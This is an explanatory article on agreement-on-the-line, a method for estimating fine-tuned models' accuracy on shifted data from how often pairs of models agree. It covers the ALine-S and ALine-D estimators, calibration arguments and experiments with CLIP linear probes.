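# Agreement-on-the-Line for Fine-Tuned Language and Foundation Models

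## Estimating accuracy without labels for fine-tuned models

Agreement-on-the-line is a regularity that researchers use to estimate a model's accuracy on a new kind of data that nobody has labelled with correct answers. The estimate is based on how often two models give the same answer, which is easy to measure. Researchers first described the regularity in neural networks trained from scratch. Many systems in practical use are instead made by fine-tuning, in which a developer takes a foundation model, already trained on a very large and general collection of text or images, and briefly adjusts it for one task. It is not obvious that the regularity also holds for fine-tuned models.

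### From Wikipedia to product reviews

Suppose a team fine-tunes a language model to answer questions about Wikipedia articles. The team has tens of thousands of questions with correct answers, and it holds some out to measure the model's accuracy on Wikipedia. Now it wants to use the model on product reviews, where a shopper might ask whether a kettle is noisy and the model should find the answer in a buyer's review. The team can easily collect reviews, but it has no correct answers to questions about them, and those are harder to get. It needs to estimate the model's accuracy on reviews without those answers.

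Miller, Krauth and colleagues (2020), in *The Effect of Natural Distribution Shift on Question Answering Models*, tested models on new kinds of text for which the correct answers were known. The models had been built for *SQuAD* (Rajpurkar, Zhang and colleagues, 2016), a collection of more than 100,000 questions that crowdworkers wrote about Wikipedia paragraphs. The answer to each question is a stretch of text from the paragraph. Miller, Krauth and colleagues repeated the SQuAD procedure on New York Times articles, Reddit posts and Amazon reviews of home and kitchen products, then ran over 100 existing SQuAD models on the new questions. They scored the models by F1, which measures how far an answer overlaps with the correct one on a scale from 0 to 100. The average model lost 3.8 points on the newspaper articles, 14.0 on Reddit and 17.4 on the reviews. The researchers also took the test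 themselves and lost only 3.0 points on the reviews, so harder questions cannot fully explain the models' drop.

Subtracting 17 points from a model's Wikipedia score would not reliably predict its score on Amazon reviews, because the loss varied a great deal between models. A BERT-Large baseline fell from 92.7 to 80.8, while an older system fell from 77.2 to 56.2. XLNet had the best Wikipedia score, 95.1, but scored 81.7 on the reviews, four points below a variant that had done slightly worse on Wikipedia. Miller, Krauth and colleagues tried to predict the losses from the types of answer, the grammatical distance between question and answer, and the kind of reasoning required, but none of these explained more than a small part. Labelling the new data would measure accuracy directly, but their Amazon set alone took at least three crowdworker answers to each of nearly 10,000 questions.

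### Data and scores

Data from the same source as the fine-tuning data are in-distribution (ID). Data for the same task from a different source are out-of-distribution (OOD), or shifted. The team in the example has labelled ID data and unlabelled OOD data, and it wants a score on the OOD data. These terms are defined relative to the fine-tuning data, not the foundation model's pretraining data. *Predicting the Performance of Foundation Models via Agreement-on-the-Line* (Saxena, Kim and colleagues, 2024), the main study of the regularity in fine-tuned models, counts Reddit questions as OOD even though the pretraining text of some of its models included Reddit posts.

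For classification, the score is accuracy, the share of inputs on which the model picks the correct label. For question answering, SQuAD has two scores. Exact match is the percentage of answers that match a reference answer word for word, ignoring punctuation and the articles "a", "an" and "the". F1 gives partial credit by treating the model's answer and the reference answer as bags of words and taking the harmonic mean of precision (the share of the model's words that appear in the reference) and recall (the share of the reference's words that appear in the model's answer).

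Rajpurkar and colleagues mention a pair of human answers that shows how exact match and F1 differ: "monsoon trough" and "movement of the monsoon trough". If the longer answer is the reference, exact match is 0. The reference has four words without the article, so precision is 2/2, recall is 2/4, and F1 is about 0.67. When a question has several reference answers, the best match counts, and the final score is the average over all questions. Humans scored 77.0% on exact match and 86.8% on F1 in the original SQuAD test, and most of their mismatches were harmless differences like this one.

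Agreement is the share of inputs on which two models give the same answer. For question answering, Saxena and colleagues compute it as the F1 overlap between the two models' answers, treating one model's answer as the reference. *Agreement-on-the-Line* (Baek, Jiang and colleagues, 2022) points out that accuracy is agreement with a perfect classifier. But agreement between two real models needs no labels, so the team can already measure it on product reviews.

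Agreement between models is, by itself, weak evidence of their accuracy. If two models each answer 80 of 100 yes-or-no questions correctly, they agree on all 100 when they miss the same 20, but on only 60 when their mistakes don't overlap at all. Agreement depends as much on how many mistakes the models share as on how many they make, and this causes most of the difficulty in using it to estimate the accuracy of fine-tuned models.

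Researchers call the set of models whose agreement they measure an ensemble. They use it only to form pairs of models to compare, so ten models make 45 pairs. The models don't vote on a joint answer, as the word usually implies elsewhere in machine learning.

Researchers plot both accuracy and agreement after a probit transform, written Φ⁻¹, which is the inverse of the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution. It converts a share into the point on the bell curve that has that share of the area to its left. A share of 50% becomes 0, 84% becomes about 1, and 97.5% becomes about 1.96. The transform stretches the ends of the scale, so that going from 90% to 99% covers more than four times the distance from 50% to 59%. This helps because a score cannot pass 100%, and a straight line through raw scores eventually reaches that limit. The transform modestly improved the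 fit in the Wikipedia-to-Amazon comparison, where a straight line had an R² of 0.89 on raw F1 scores and 0.94 after the transform. R² is the share of variation that a fitted line explains, and 1 means a perfect fit.

Last comes the measure of how good an estimate is. Mean absolute percentage error (MAPE) takes the gap between the estimated and the true score, divides it by the true score, and averages the result over models:

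MAPE = average of |estimated score − true score| / true score × 100%

MAPE measures error as a percentage of a model's true accuracy, not in accuracy points. An estimate that is off by four points has an error of 5% if the true accuracy is 80, but 10% if it is 40. The same error in points therefore produces a higher MAPE on shifts where the models do badly.

### Base models, heads and light fine-tuning

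The base model is the foundation model that a developer copies and fine-tunes. It turns an input into features, which are long lists of numbers that represent the input. A head is a small final layer that turns these features into an answer. For classification, the head computes one score per class. For SQuAD-style questions, it computes two scores for every token (a word or piece of a word) in the passage, one for the start of the answer and one for the end. A passage of N tokens has N × N possible pairs of start and end, and the model returns the text from the start to the end of the highest-scoring pair.

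In linear probing, the developer trains only the head, and the base model stays frozen. In full fine-tuning, the developer updates the base model as well, usually with a small learning rate, so that each training step changes the weights only slightly. Full fine-tuning gets expensive for big models, and Hu, Shen and colleagues (2021), in *LoRA*, proposed a cheaper substitute. They freeze each pretrained weight matrix W₀ and add the product of two thin matrices to it:

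W = W₀ + BA

If W₀ has d rows and k columns, then B has d rows and r columns and A has r rows and k columns, where the rank r is much smaller than d or k. Training updates only A and B. For GPT-3, whose matrices are up to 12,288 wide, Hu and colleagues found that a rank of one or two can be enough. At rank two, a square matrix of that width has about 49,000 trainable parameters instead of 151 million. A starts random and B starts at zero, so their product is zero and training begins from an exact copy of the base model.

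Saxena and colleagues count LoRA as full fine-tuning because both methods change the features and showed similar trends in their experiments. That seems reasonable for their purpose, though LoRA's low-rank changes are more restricted than those full fine-tuning allows.

Measuring agreement requires several fine-tuned models, and the natural way to get them is to repeat the same fine-tuning with something changed between runs. Saxena and colleagues compare three sources of diversity, changing one at a time. With random heads, each run starts from different random weights in the head. With data ordering, each run sees the same training examples in a different order. With data subsetting, each run trains on its own random sample of the data, which is 10% of the total in their main experiments and 30% or 50% in others. They also stop runs after different numbers of passes through the data so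 that the models' accuracies vary enough to reveal a line.

### Accuracy-on-the-line

The line in question comes from earlier work on accuracy alone. Theory had offered only loose guarantees about shifted data. A typical result bounds the gap between a model's ID and OOD accuracy by some measure of distance between the two kinds of data, which leaves a wide band in which a model could land anywhere. Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021), in *Accuracy on the Line*, looked at where models actually land. They trained more than 3,000 of them, mostly on images, and plotted each as a point with its ID accuracy on one axis and its OOD accuracy on the other, both after the probit transform. On many shifts the points fell almost exactly on a straight line:

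Φ⁻¹(OOD accuracy) = a · Φ⁻¹(ID accuracy) + b

The fits were tight. R² was 0.995 for 1,060 models trained on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs in ten classes, and tested on CIFAR-10.1, a later re-creation of its test set. It was 0.984 for 162 models tested on satellite images from later years. Old methods such as nearest neighbours and random forests lay on the same line as modern neural networks. Training for longer, on more data or with different settings moved a model along the line. Models were generally less accurate OOD than ID, but the size of the drop could be predicted from their ID accuracy.

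ID accuracy does not always predict OOD accuracy. On Camelyon17, a set of tissue images whose OOD data come from a hospital absent from the training set, models with 95% ID accuracy had OOD accuracies from about 50%, which is chance, to 95%. Pretraining can also change the line. On photographs from wildlife cameras, models pretrained on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, followed a different line from models trained from scratch, although the two groups shared a line on CIFAR-10 and the satellite images. A team working with fine-tuned models therefore cannot assume that its models lie on a line fitted to other models.

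The team cannot fit its own accuracy line without OOD labels, because estimating the slope a and intercept b requires the OOD accuracy of several models. Baek and colleagues note that even checking whether a line exists requires OOD labels. A team that had those labels could measure its model's OOD accuracy directly. The team also cannot rely on a line from a different shift, because each shift has its own. On raw F1 scores, Miller, Krauth and colleagues found that the slopes for SQuAD models were 1.02 for newspaper articles, 1.19 for Reddit and 1.36 for Amazon reviews.

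### Why similar copies are a problem

Baek and colleagues found that, for neural networks trained from scratch, agreement between models falls on nearly the same line as accuracy, so their algorithm, ALine, can fit the accuracy line without OOD labels. For fine-tuned models, the difficulty is that agreement has to drop by about the right amount when accuracy drops. Suppose the accuracy line takes a model that scores 92.7 on Wikipedia to 80.8 on product reviews, as happened to the BERT-Large baseline. If agreement follows the same line, two models with an agreement of 92.7 on Wikipedia must have an agreement of only 80.8 on reviews.

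Now suppose the two models are so alike that their agreement falls only from 92.7 to 91. The team would fit a line close to the diagonal and conclude that its model will score about 91 on reviews, which is ten points too high. Overestimating accuracy is the more dangerous mistake, because the team would release a model it should have held back.

There are good reasons to expect fine-tuned copies of one base model to be too alike. Baek and colleagues trained networks from scratch, some for hundreds of epochs (passes through the training data), so two runs could easily diverge by chance. Two linear probes differ only in their heads, and training both on the same labelled examples pulls those heads towards the same solution. Full fine-tuning with a small learning rate for a few epochs leaves all the copies close to the base model. Saxena and colleagues suspect that such models may "revert back"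 to their pretrained behaviour on unfamiliar inputs. If so, the copies would make the same mistakes on product reviews, because the mistakes would come from the base model they share.

It is still unclear whether varying the head, the data order or the choice of data makes lightly fine-tuned copies disagree enough on shifted data for the agreement line to match the accuracy line. Disagreement on ID data would not be sufficient evidence, because the slope depends on how agreement changes between ID and OOD data. Too much disagreement on OOD data would also be a problem. If agreement between the copies fell faster than their accuracy, the line would be too steep, and the team would underrate a model that works.

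## Networks trained from scratch and the estimators built on their agreement

Baek and colleagues discovered agreement-on-the-line by testing hundreds of neural networks on more than 20 shifts. For most shifts they reused models that Miller, Taori and colleagues had collected to study accuracy-on-the-line, with at least 150 models per shift. For ImageNet they added 50 publicly available classifiers. The models included vision transformers and many kinds of convolutional network. Most were trained from scratch, but 29 of the 467 CIFAR-10 models started from ImageNet weights. Baek and colleagues also introduced ALine-S and ALine-D, two algorithms that later studies apply to fine-tuned models.

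### How closely the lines match

For each shift, Baek and colleagues fitted one line to the accuracies of single models and another to the agreement of pairs, after applying the probit transform to both. They describe agreement-on-the-line as a combination of three properties:

1. When ID and OOD accuracy have a strong linear relation, with an R² of at least 0.95, ID and OOD agreement do too.
2. When both relations are strong, the two lines have almost the same slope and intercept.
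3. When the relation for accuracy is weak, with an R² of at most 0.75, the relation for agreement is similarly weak.

The cut-offs were chosen only to sort eight shifts into strong and weak. Across a wider set of shifts, the lines gradually moved closer together as R² rose.

The table below gives the fits for those eight shifts. CIFAR-10.1, CIFAR-10.2 and ImageNetV2 are re-creations of existing test sets, and CIFAR-10C consists of CIFAR-10 images with artificial corruptions such as fog or snow.

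| Shift | Slope, accuracy | Slope, agreement | Intercept, accuracy | Intercept, agreement | R², accuracy | R², agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10.1 | 0.842 | 0.857 | −0.216 | −0.205 | 0.999 | 0.997 |
| CIFAR-10.2 | 0.768 | 0.839 | −0.287 | −0.226 | 0.999 | 0.996 |
| ImageNetV2 | 0.946 | 0.972 | −0.309 | −0.274 | 0.997 | 0.993 |
| CIFAR-10C, fog | 0.834 | 0.870 | −0.228 | −0.239 | 0.995 | 0.996 |
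| CIFAR-10C, snow | 0.762 | 0.766 | −0.289 | −0.266 | 0.974 | 0.974 |
| Satellite images (fMoW) | 0.952 | 0.954 | −0.163 | −0.121 | 0.998 | 0.995 |
| Tissue images (Camelyon17) | 0.373 | 0.381 | 0.046 | 0.075 | 0.263 | 0.226 |
| Wildlife cameras (iWildCam) | 0.700 | 0.411 | −0.037 | −0.094 | 0.738 | 0.424 |

The slopes for Camelyon17 look like a good match, but the points scatter so widely around both lines that the match means little.

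For a model with 95% ID accuracy, the accuracy line gives an OOD accuracy of 87.9% on CIFAR-10.1, and the agreement line gives 88.6%. On CIFAR-10.2, the two lines give 83.6% and 87.6%, so an estimate from the agreement line would be four points too high.

Baek and colleagues also tested whether the slopes differ by more than chance. They drew 1,000 random groups of ten models, fitted both lines in each group and subtracted the agreement slope from the accuracy slope. Equal slopes remain plausible if the middle 95% of these differences includes zero. This range included zero on five of the six strong shifts. On CIFAR-10.2 it ran from −0.120 to −0.030, so the agreement line was steeper than the accuracy line. Passing this test is limited evidence of equal slopes because groups of ten are small. The range for ImageNetV2, −0.072 to 0.061, would also fit a true difference about as large as the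 one on CIFAR-10.2.

Agreement-on-the-line doesn't follow from accuracy-on-the-line. Older methods such as random forests share an accuracy line with neural networks. But when Baek and colleagues measured agreement between pairs from the same family on foggy CIFAR-10 images, only the neural networks had an agreement line that matched the accuracy line. Some other families also had straight agreement lines, but with a different slope and intercept. There is no general explanation for this. *Demystifying Disagreement-on-the-Line in High Dimensions* (Lee, Moniri and colleagues, 2023) proves a version of the relation, but only for an idealised setting with Gaussian inputs.

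The third property makes the method attractive in practice. A team can check whether agreement lies on a line without any OOD labels, and if it does, the team has some reason to believe that accuracy does too. But this is an observed regularity, and it can fail. Agreement depends only on the inputs and the models, so if the correct answers change while the inputs stay the same, accuracy falls and agreement doesn't change. Lee and colleagues make this point, and in their experiments disagreement followed a line even on shifts where the error rate showed no clear linear trend.

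### ALine-S

Both algorithms need several models, labelled ID data that the models did not train on, and unlabelled OOD data. Some notation keeps the steps short. All four quantities are on the probit scale:

- p₁ is the ID accuracy of model 1
- w₁ is the OOD accuracy of model 1, which is unknown
- s₁₂ is the ID agreement of models 1 and 2
- t₁₂ is the OOD agreement of models 1 and 2

Agreement-on-the-line then amounts to two equations with the same slope a and intercept b:

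w₁ = a · p₁ + b

t₁₂ = a · s₁₂ + b

ALine-S computes the probit-transformed ID agreement s and OOD agreement t for every pair of models, then uses ordinary least squares to find the a and b that minimise the sum of (t − a · s − b)² over all pairs. It puts each model's probit-transformed ID accuracy into the fitted line to get w, then undoes the transform, so the estimated OOD accuracy of model 1 is Φ(w₁). The method uses labels only to compute ID accuracy. It assumes that the accuracy line has the same slope and intercept as the agreement line, and if the agreement points fit their line well, this assumption is the only place where the method can go badly wrong.

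Suppose the agreement line has a slope of 0.8 and an intercept of −0.3, and a team has three models with ID accuracies of 80%, 85% and 88%:

| ID accuracy | p | w = 0.8 · p − 0.3 | Estimated OOD accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 0.842 | 0.373 | 65% |
| 85% | 1.036 | 0.529 | 70% |
| 88% | 1.175 | 0.640 | 74% |

Each model loses about 14 or 15 points, and the gap between the best and the worst widens from eight points to nine.

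The appendix of *Predicting the Performance of Foundation Models via Agreement-on-the-Line* has a mistake in its description of ALine-S. It fits a and b on the probit scale, but its last line multiplies the raw ID accuracy by a and adds b. For the 85% model, that would give 0.8 × 0.85 − 0.3 = 0.38, an estimate of 38% instead of 70%. The original description by Baek and colleagues uses the probit scale throughout.

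### ALine-D

ALine-S uses OOD agreement only to fit the line, so two models with the same ID accuracy always receive the same estimate, even if one disagrees with every other model on the OOD data and the other doesn't. ALine-D takes these differences in agreement into account.

Averaging the accuracy equation over models 1 and 2 gives

½(w₁ + w₂) = a · ½(p₁ + p₂) + b

The agreement equation for the same pair, rearranged, gives b = t₁₂ − a · s₁₂. Substituting this for b produces

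½(w₁ + w₂) = t₁₂ + a · [½(p₁ + p₂) − s₁₂]

The team can measure everything on the right side, using the slope a from the same fit as in ALine-S. The two unknowns on the left are the models' out-of-distribution accuracies. Each pair of models gives one such equation, so with enough pairs the team can solve for each model's accuracy.

Three models are the minimum. If c₁₂, c₁₃ and c₂₃ stand for the right-hand sides of the three pairs, the equations are

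½w₁ + ½w₂ = c₁₂

½w₁ + ½w₃ = c₁₃

½w₂ + ½w₃ = c₂₃

Adding the two equations that contain w₁ and subtracting the third gives w₁ = c₁₂ + c₁₃ − c₂₃. Similarly, w₂ = c₁₂ + c₂₃ − c₁₃ and w₃ = c₁₃ + c₂₃ − c₁₂. Two models would give only one equation for two unknowns. Ten models give 45 equations for ten unknowns, which usually have no exact solution, so ALine-D uses the least-squares solution.

To continue the example, suppose the three models have the following agreement rates, invented so that the fitted line again has a slope of 0.8 and an intercept of −0.3.

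| Pair | ID agreement | OOD agreement | OOD agreement on the fitted line |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% and 85% models | 81.6% | 67.0% | 66.3% |
| 80% and 88% models | 84.1% | 67.7% | 69.1% |
| 85% and 88% models | 86.4% | 72.6% | 71.9% |

The right-hand sides are 0.471, 0.467 and 0.605, and solving the equations gives w = 0.333, 0.609 and 0.600. ALine-D therefore estimates OOD accuracies of 63%, 73% and 73%, compared with 65%, 70% and 74% from ALine-S. The estimate for the 85% model rises because that model agrees with both of the others slightly more often than the line predicts. If every pair lay exactly on the line, the two algorithms would give the same estimates.

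### How accurate the estimates are

Baek and colleagues tested both algorithms on ten shifts. On the eight with strong linear relations, ALine-D's average error in estimating OOD accuracy ranged from 0.27 to 3.93 points, and ALine-S did the same or slightly worse. CIFAR-10.2, which failed the slope test, had the largest error of the eight, about as large as expected from the mismatch between its two lines. On the two shifts with weak relations, ALine-D was off by about five points.

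The strongest competing method was average thresholded confidence (ATC). It sets a threshold on the model's confidence so that the share of ID inputs above it equals the model's ID accuracy, then estimates OOD accuracy as the share of OOD inputs above the same threshold. Its errors were often close to ALine-D's, for example 1.21 points against 1.11 on CIFAR-10.1, and it did better on ImageNetV2 (1.14 against 2.06). But ATC estimated the accuracy of weak models poorly, while ALine-D worked about equally well for weak and strong models. On RxRx1, a set of cell images from different experimental batches, ATC was off by 2.97 points and ALine-D by 0.27.

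One of their experiments tested models that resemble each other. They trained a single ResNet18 (a common image classifier with 18 layers) on CIFAR-10, recorded its answers every five epochs, and treated these checkpoints as the set of models. The checkpoints share their starting weights, their data and most of their training history. Their agreement still gave a line that matched the accuracy line, and ALine-D was off by 2.19 points on CIFAR-10.1. The same procedure with a ResNet50 on ImageNet gave an error of 3.61 points on ImageNetV2. Both errors are nearly twice as large as those for independently trained models, so similarity makes the estimates less accurate, but the method still works here.

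Fewer than 15 models were generally enough, and on foggy CIFAR-10 images the error was already below 1.8 points with three. The relation also held for the F1 scores of question-answering models when the text shifted from Wikipedia to Amazon reviews.

*ODP-Bench* (Yu, Li and colleagues, 2025) is less encouraging about label-free estimates in general. It tested ten estimation methods, including ATC and one based on agreement, on 1,444 trained models and 29 OOD datasets, measuring how well each method's scores ranked models by their true OOD performance. Most methods did well on synthetic corruptions such as CIFAR-10C but generally failed on natural shifts. Earlier studies had relied heavily on synthetic corruptions, which may have made the methods look better than they are. These results may not carry over to ALine, because ranking models is a different task from estimating accuracy to within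 a few points. However, many of the models in ODP-Bench started from pretrained weights, some of them from CLIP, so they are closer to the fine-tuned case than most of Baek and colleagues' networks.

### When disagreement equals error

ALine requires accuracy and agreement to follow the same line, but they need not be equal. Jiang, Nagarajan and colleagues (2021), in *Assessing Generalization of SGD via Disagreement*, found cases where the two are about equal. They trained pairs of networks on the same data with different random seeds, and the networks in a pair disagreed about as often as each was wrong. This is not guaranteed, since the two networks' mistakes could overlap completely or not at all.

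They call the relation the generalization disagreement equality. In its exact form it concerns averages over many training runs:

average disagreement between two runs = average test error of one run

Nakkiran and Bansal had earlier reported the same equality for networks trained on separate datasets. It was more surprising for networks that had seen the same data, since one would expect those to make many of the same mistakes. Jiang and colleagues compared several sources of randomness by training 100 ResNet18 models for each on 10,000 CIFAR-10 images:

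| What differs between runs | Test error | Disagreement | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data and starting weights | 33.6% | 34.8% | 1.2 points |
| Data only | 34.1% | 35.4% | 1.3 points |
| Starting weights only | 33.7% | 30.7% | 3.0 points |
| Data order only | 33.5% | 30.2% | 3.3 points |

Runs that shared their data did agree a little more than the equality requires, but only by about three points.

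They also proved that the equality must hold if the set of runs is calibrated. Calibration depends on how the runs' votes split, although nobody combines the votes into a prediction. Suppose 80% of the training runs label a picture "cat" and 20% label it "dog". The runs are calibrated if 80% of all the pictures with this split are cats, and the same holds for every other split.

The proof is short when there are two classes, such as cats and dogs. Among the pictures that a share q of the runs label as cats, two runs picked at random disagree when one predicts "cat" and the other "dog", which happens with probability q(1 − q) + (1 − q)q = 2q(1 − q). Calibration implies that a share q of these pictures are cats, and a random run is wrong on those with probability 1 − q. The remaining share 1 − q are dogs, and a random run is wrong on those with probability q. The error rate is therefore also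 2q(1 − q). When the runs split 80 to 20, for example, both rates are 32%. Since disagreement equals error for every q, the two are equal over the whole dataset.

Without calibration, the equality between disagreement and test error can fail badly. Kirsch and Gal (2022), in *A Note on "Assessing Generalization of SGD via Disagreement"*, give a two-class example in which class A is correct 70% of the time but the model picks it only 20% of the time. Disagreement is 32%, because the model's predictions split 80 to 20 between the two classes, but the error rate is 62%.

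Jiang and colleagues showed that the gap between disagreement and error is at most a particular measure of miscalibration, so the two are approximately equal when calibration approximately holds. Kirsch and Gal object that this makes the argument circular for anyone who wants to estimate accuracy without labels. Calibration has to hold on the new data, and checking it requires labels that could be used to measure the error directly. Jiang and colleagues acknowledge the problem in the final version of their paper and suggest that calibration may be safe to assume on ID data.

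The calibration assumption is much harder to defend on OOD data. Kirsch and Gal trained 25 networks on CIFAR-10 and tested them on CIFAR-10 and on CINIC-10, which mixes CIFAR-10 images with shrunken ImageNet images of the same classes. Calibration got worse as the networks disagreed more, even on ID data, and was markedly worse overall on the shifted data. The theoretical guarantee is therefore weakest there, where a team would want to use it. However, Kirsch and Gal also found that test error rose almost linearly with disagreement, up to a constant offset, and that calibration did not explain the trend. This relation is closer to agreement-on-the-line than to equality between disagreement and test error, though their experiment did not compare ID with OOD agreement.

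Jiang and colleagues also tested pretrained models. They trained ResNet50 networks on PACS, a dataset with the same seven classes in photographs, art, cartoons and sketches, and tested each network on every style. For networks that started from ImageNet weights, the equality held approximately on all but three of the pairs of training and test styles, and it often held better than for networks that started from random weights. They had expected the opposite, because shared pretrained features should make models disagree too rarely. This is an early hint that agreement can still be informative when models share a starting point, although they describe their results under shift as preliminary.

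### Naive agreement

The equality suggests a simple estimator, which later studies call naive agreement. It estimates two models' OOD accuracy as the rate at which they agree on the OOD data, without using ID data or fitting a line.

The ALine-D equation shows what naive agreement leaves out. Moving t₁₂ to the left gives

½(w₁ + w₂) − t₁₂ = a · [½(p₁ + p₂) − s₁₂]

The left side is the gap between accuracy and agreement on OOD data, and the bracket on the right is the same gap on ID data. Naive agreement assumes that the OOD gap is zero. If agreement-on-the-line holds, this assumption is correct only when the ID gap is also zero. ALine-D uses the ID labels, which the team already has, to measure the ID gap and correct for it.

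The correction can be large for similar models. Suppose two models are each 80% accurate on ID data and agree on 95% of it, and the line has the slope of 0.8 and intercept of −0.3 from the earlier example. Their OOD agreement is then about 85% and their OOD accuracy about 65%, so naive agreement overestimates accuracy by 20 points, an error that ALine corrects.

In the experiments of Baek and colleagues, naive agreement was off by 2.57 to 8.99 points on the eight strong shifts and was worse than ALine-D on every one. The difference is larger for fine-tuned models. On the image shifts with strong agreement lines that Saxena and colleagues tested, naive agreement had a MAPE of 17% to 141%, compared with 2% to 14% for ALine-S. The 141% came from satellite images, where the estimate was on average more than twice the true accuracy. The two methods did about equally well on text classification,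 but a team without OOD labels has no good way of knowing when to trust naive agreement.

### A control with heavy training

Saxena and colleagues use three sources of diversity in fine-tuning. If the agreement line doesn't match the accuracy line for one of them, the cause could be the source itself or the small amount of training. To separate the two, they trained ResNet18 networks on CIFAR-10 from scratch for up to 200 epochs, varying one source at a time, and tested the networks on the snow images of CIFAR-10C. The agreement line matched the accuracy line whichever source they varied.

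This control covers only one architecture and one synthetic shift, and its result appears as a plot without estimation errors. But it fits the CIFAR-10 results of Jiang and colleagues, in which disagreement differed by only a few points between changing the data order alone and changing the data itself. It also fits the checkpoint experiment, in which a single training run produced enough variety. Shuffling the data can evidently produce a matching line when training is long. If it does not for a fine-tuned model, the likely cause is a weak source of randomness combined with very little training.

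## Linear classifiers on frozen CLIP features

Linear probing is the simplest setting for testing the effects of weak randomness and very little training, because only the head can differ between runs. Saxena and colleagues used OpenCLIP ViT-B/32, an open version of CLIP trained on LAION-2B, a collection of about two billion captioned images from the web. CLIP learns to match images with their captions, and its features suit many image tasks without further training, so linear probing is a common way to adapt it.

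### Which source of diversity works

Saxena and colleagues trained a group of heads on CIFAR-10 for each source of diversity. In the data-ordering and data-subsetting groups, all runs start from the same head. They then applied ALine to the 19 corruptions of CIFAR-10C and averaged the errors. They repeated the comparison with full fine-tuning of CLIP.

| Source of diversity | MAPE, linear probing | MAPE, full fine-tuning |
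|---|---|---|
| Random heads | 14.64% | 29.37% |
| Data ordering | 37.01% | 69.98% |
| Data subsetting | 35.85% | 33.57% |

The linear-probing errors come from ALine-D. Saxena and colleagues do not specify which version of ALine they used for full fine-tuning.

All the linear probes lay on the same accuracy line, whichever source varied, so the differences between the rows come from agreement. Random heads cut the average error by more than half, to 14.64%. About 70% of the remaining error comes from four noise and blur corruptions on which agreement doesn't follow a tight line. On the other 15 corruptions, the average error was 5.44%.

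The result for full fine-tuning is weaker. Random heads still do best, but they beat data subsetting by only four points, and their error is twice as large as in linear probing. For a model that is 70% accurate, a 29% error is about 20 points, which is too much for deciding whether to release it. Saxena and colleagues show matching lines for random heads on two corruptions, JPEG compression and pixelation, but their average covers all 19 corruptions, and they don't report an average without the noisy ones.

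OfficeHome tests a shift in image style. It contains pictures of 65 everyday objects in four styles, and Saxena and colleagues trained linear probes on one style and treated the other three as OOD. The errors below come from ALine-S, so they are not directly comparable with the ALine-D errors on CIFAR-10C.

| Training style | Random heads | Data ordering | Data subsetting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Art | 14.09% | 20.67% | 120.85% |
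| Clip art | 12.23% | 28.45% | 78.49% |
| Product photos | 13.63% | 110.45% | 92.97% |
| Real-world photos | 9.95% | 33.36% | 3078% |

Random heads have the lowest error in every row, between 10% and 14%, while the errors of the others vary widely. The 3078% is probably a misprint for 30.78%. An accuracy estimate can't exceed 100%, so an average error that large would require some models to have a true accuracy of about 3% or less, on a task where guessing scores 1.5%.

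Across several learning rates and batch sizes, the agreement line for random heads also matched the accuracy line, while the lines for data ordering and subsetting did not. The lines for random heads still matched when the probes were trained on only ten labelled examples per class, or 100 images in total. These results appear as plots without estimation errors, so they don't show how accurate the estimates are.

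Each data-subsetting model sees only a tenth of the images, which could confound the comparison with the other two groups. To control for this, Saxena and colleagues also trained all three groups on 100%, 50%, 30% and 10% of CIFAR-10, with the random-heads and data-ordering models sharing one sample of the same size as each data-subsetting model's. They report these results only as plots too.

The confidence-based method ATC is an alternative to agreement. On CIFAR-10.1, ALine-D with random heads had an error of 1.95% and ATC 2.60%. ATC was better on ImageNetV2 (3.02% against 8.44%) and slightly better on satellite images (12.17% against 14.26%), although ALine-S had an error of 7.29% there. Agreement had its clearest advantage on OfficeHome, where ATC was off by 28% to 84%, depending on the target style, and ALine-D by 13% to 18%.

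### How the estimate fails

With data ordering and data subsetting, ID and OOD agreement still lie on a straight line. But Saxena and colleagues found that the line's slope is too high and that it runs close to the diagonal, where OOD agreement equals ID agreement. Anyone who fits this line will conclude that the shift barely lowers accuracy.

In the earlier example, the true accuracy line had a slope of 0.8 and an intercept of −0.3, which takes a model from 85% ID accuracy to 70% OOD accuracy. If the agreement line lies exactly on the diagonal, with a slope of 1 and an intercept of 0, ALine-S predicts 85% OOD accuracy. This is 15 points too high, a relative error of about 21% (15/70). The average error for data ordering is 37%, which is the error this prediction would have if the model's OOD accuracy were really 62%.

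ALine-D doesn't help. When agreement lies on the diagonal, a = 1 and t₁₂ = s₁₂, so the agreement terms in its equation for a pair of models cancel and leave ½(w₁ + w₂) = ½(p₁ + p₂). With three or more models, the only solution is that each model's OOD accuracy equals its ID accuracy.

A near-diagonal agreement line means that the models make the same new mistakes under the shift. Suppose two models for a two-class task are each 85% accurate on ID data and 70% accurate on OOD data, and agree on 92% of the ID data. Out of 100 ID inputs, each model gets 15 wrong, and 11 of these mistakes are shared. If agreement followed the accuracy line, it would fall to about 80% on OOD data, and the models would share about 20 of their 30 mistakes per 100 inputs. If agreement stays at 92%, they share 26, so all 15 mistakes that the shift adds to each model are shared.

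This failure is hard to detect without labels. The agreement points still lie close to a line, so they pass the usual check. A near-diagonal line could mean that the shift is mild or that the models are too similar, and agreement rates alone don't distinguish the two. It is safest to vary the head from the start.

### Why random heads may help

Saxena and colleagues showed experimentally that random heads produce matching accuracy and agreement lines on CLIP features, while data ordering and subsetting don't. They hypothesise that random initialisation matters much more for getting the right level of agreement on OOD data than on ID data. They list the lack of a theoretical explanation as a limitation.

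The following explanation is a reconstruction from how gradient descent works on a linear head. Each training step changes the head by a weighted sum of the features of the training images. The head therefore moves quickly along directions in which those features are large and barely moves along directions in which they are close to zero. With a squared loss and full-batch training, the share of the starting weight that survives along a direction is

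(1 − ηλ)ᵗ

where η is the learning rate, t is the number of steps and λ is the average squared size of the features along that direction. If ηλ is 0.01, only 0.7% of the starting weight is left after 500 steps. If λ is a thousand times smaller, 99.5% is left. The losses used for classification don't follow this formula exactly, but they also change the head only along directions present in the training features.

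The leftover weights have little effect on ID inputs, which hardly vary along those directions. But if blurred or pixelated images have sizeable features along a direction that the training images rarely used, the leftover weights will influence the model's answers. Runs with different starting heads have different leftover weights and tend to make different mistakes on these images. Runs that share a starting head also share the leftover weights, even if they shuffle the training data differently. Data subsetting changes the training images, but two random sets of 5,000 CIFAR-10 images probably have much the same main directions.

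This account fits the results, but Saxena and colleagues did not measure how much of the starting weights survive in their CLIP heads. They also did not test whether random heads lose their advantage with enough training, as this account implies they should. Training a linear head with a standard classification loss is a convex problem with no separate local solutions, so heads that started far apart should end up close together if trained long enough. Deep networks trained from scratch, in contrast, remain far apart even after long training.

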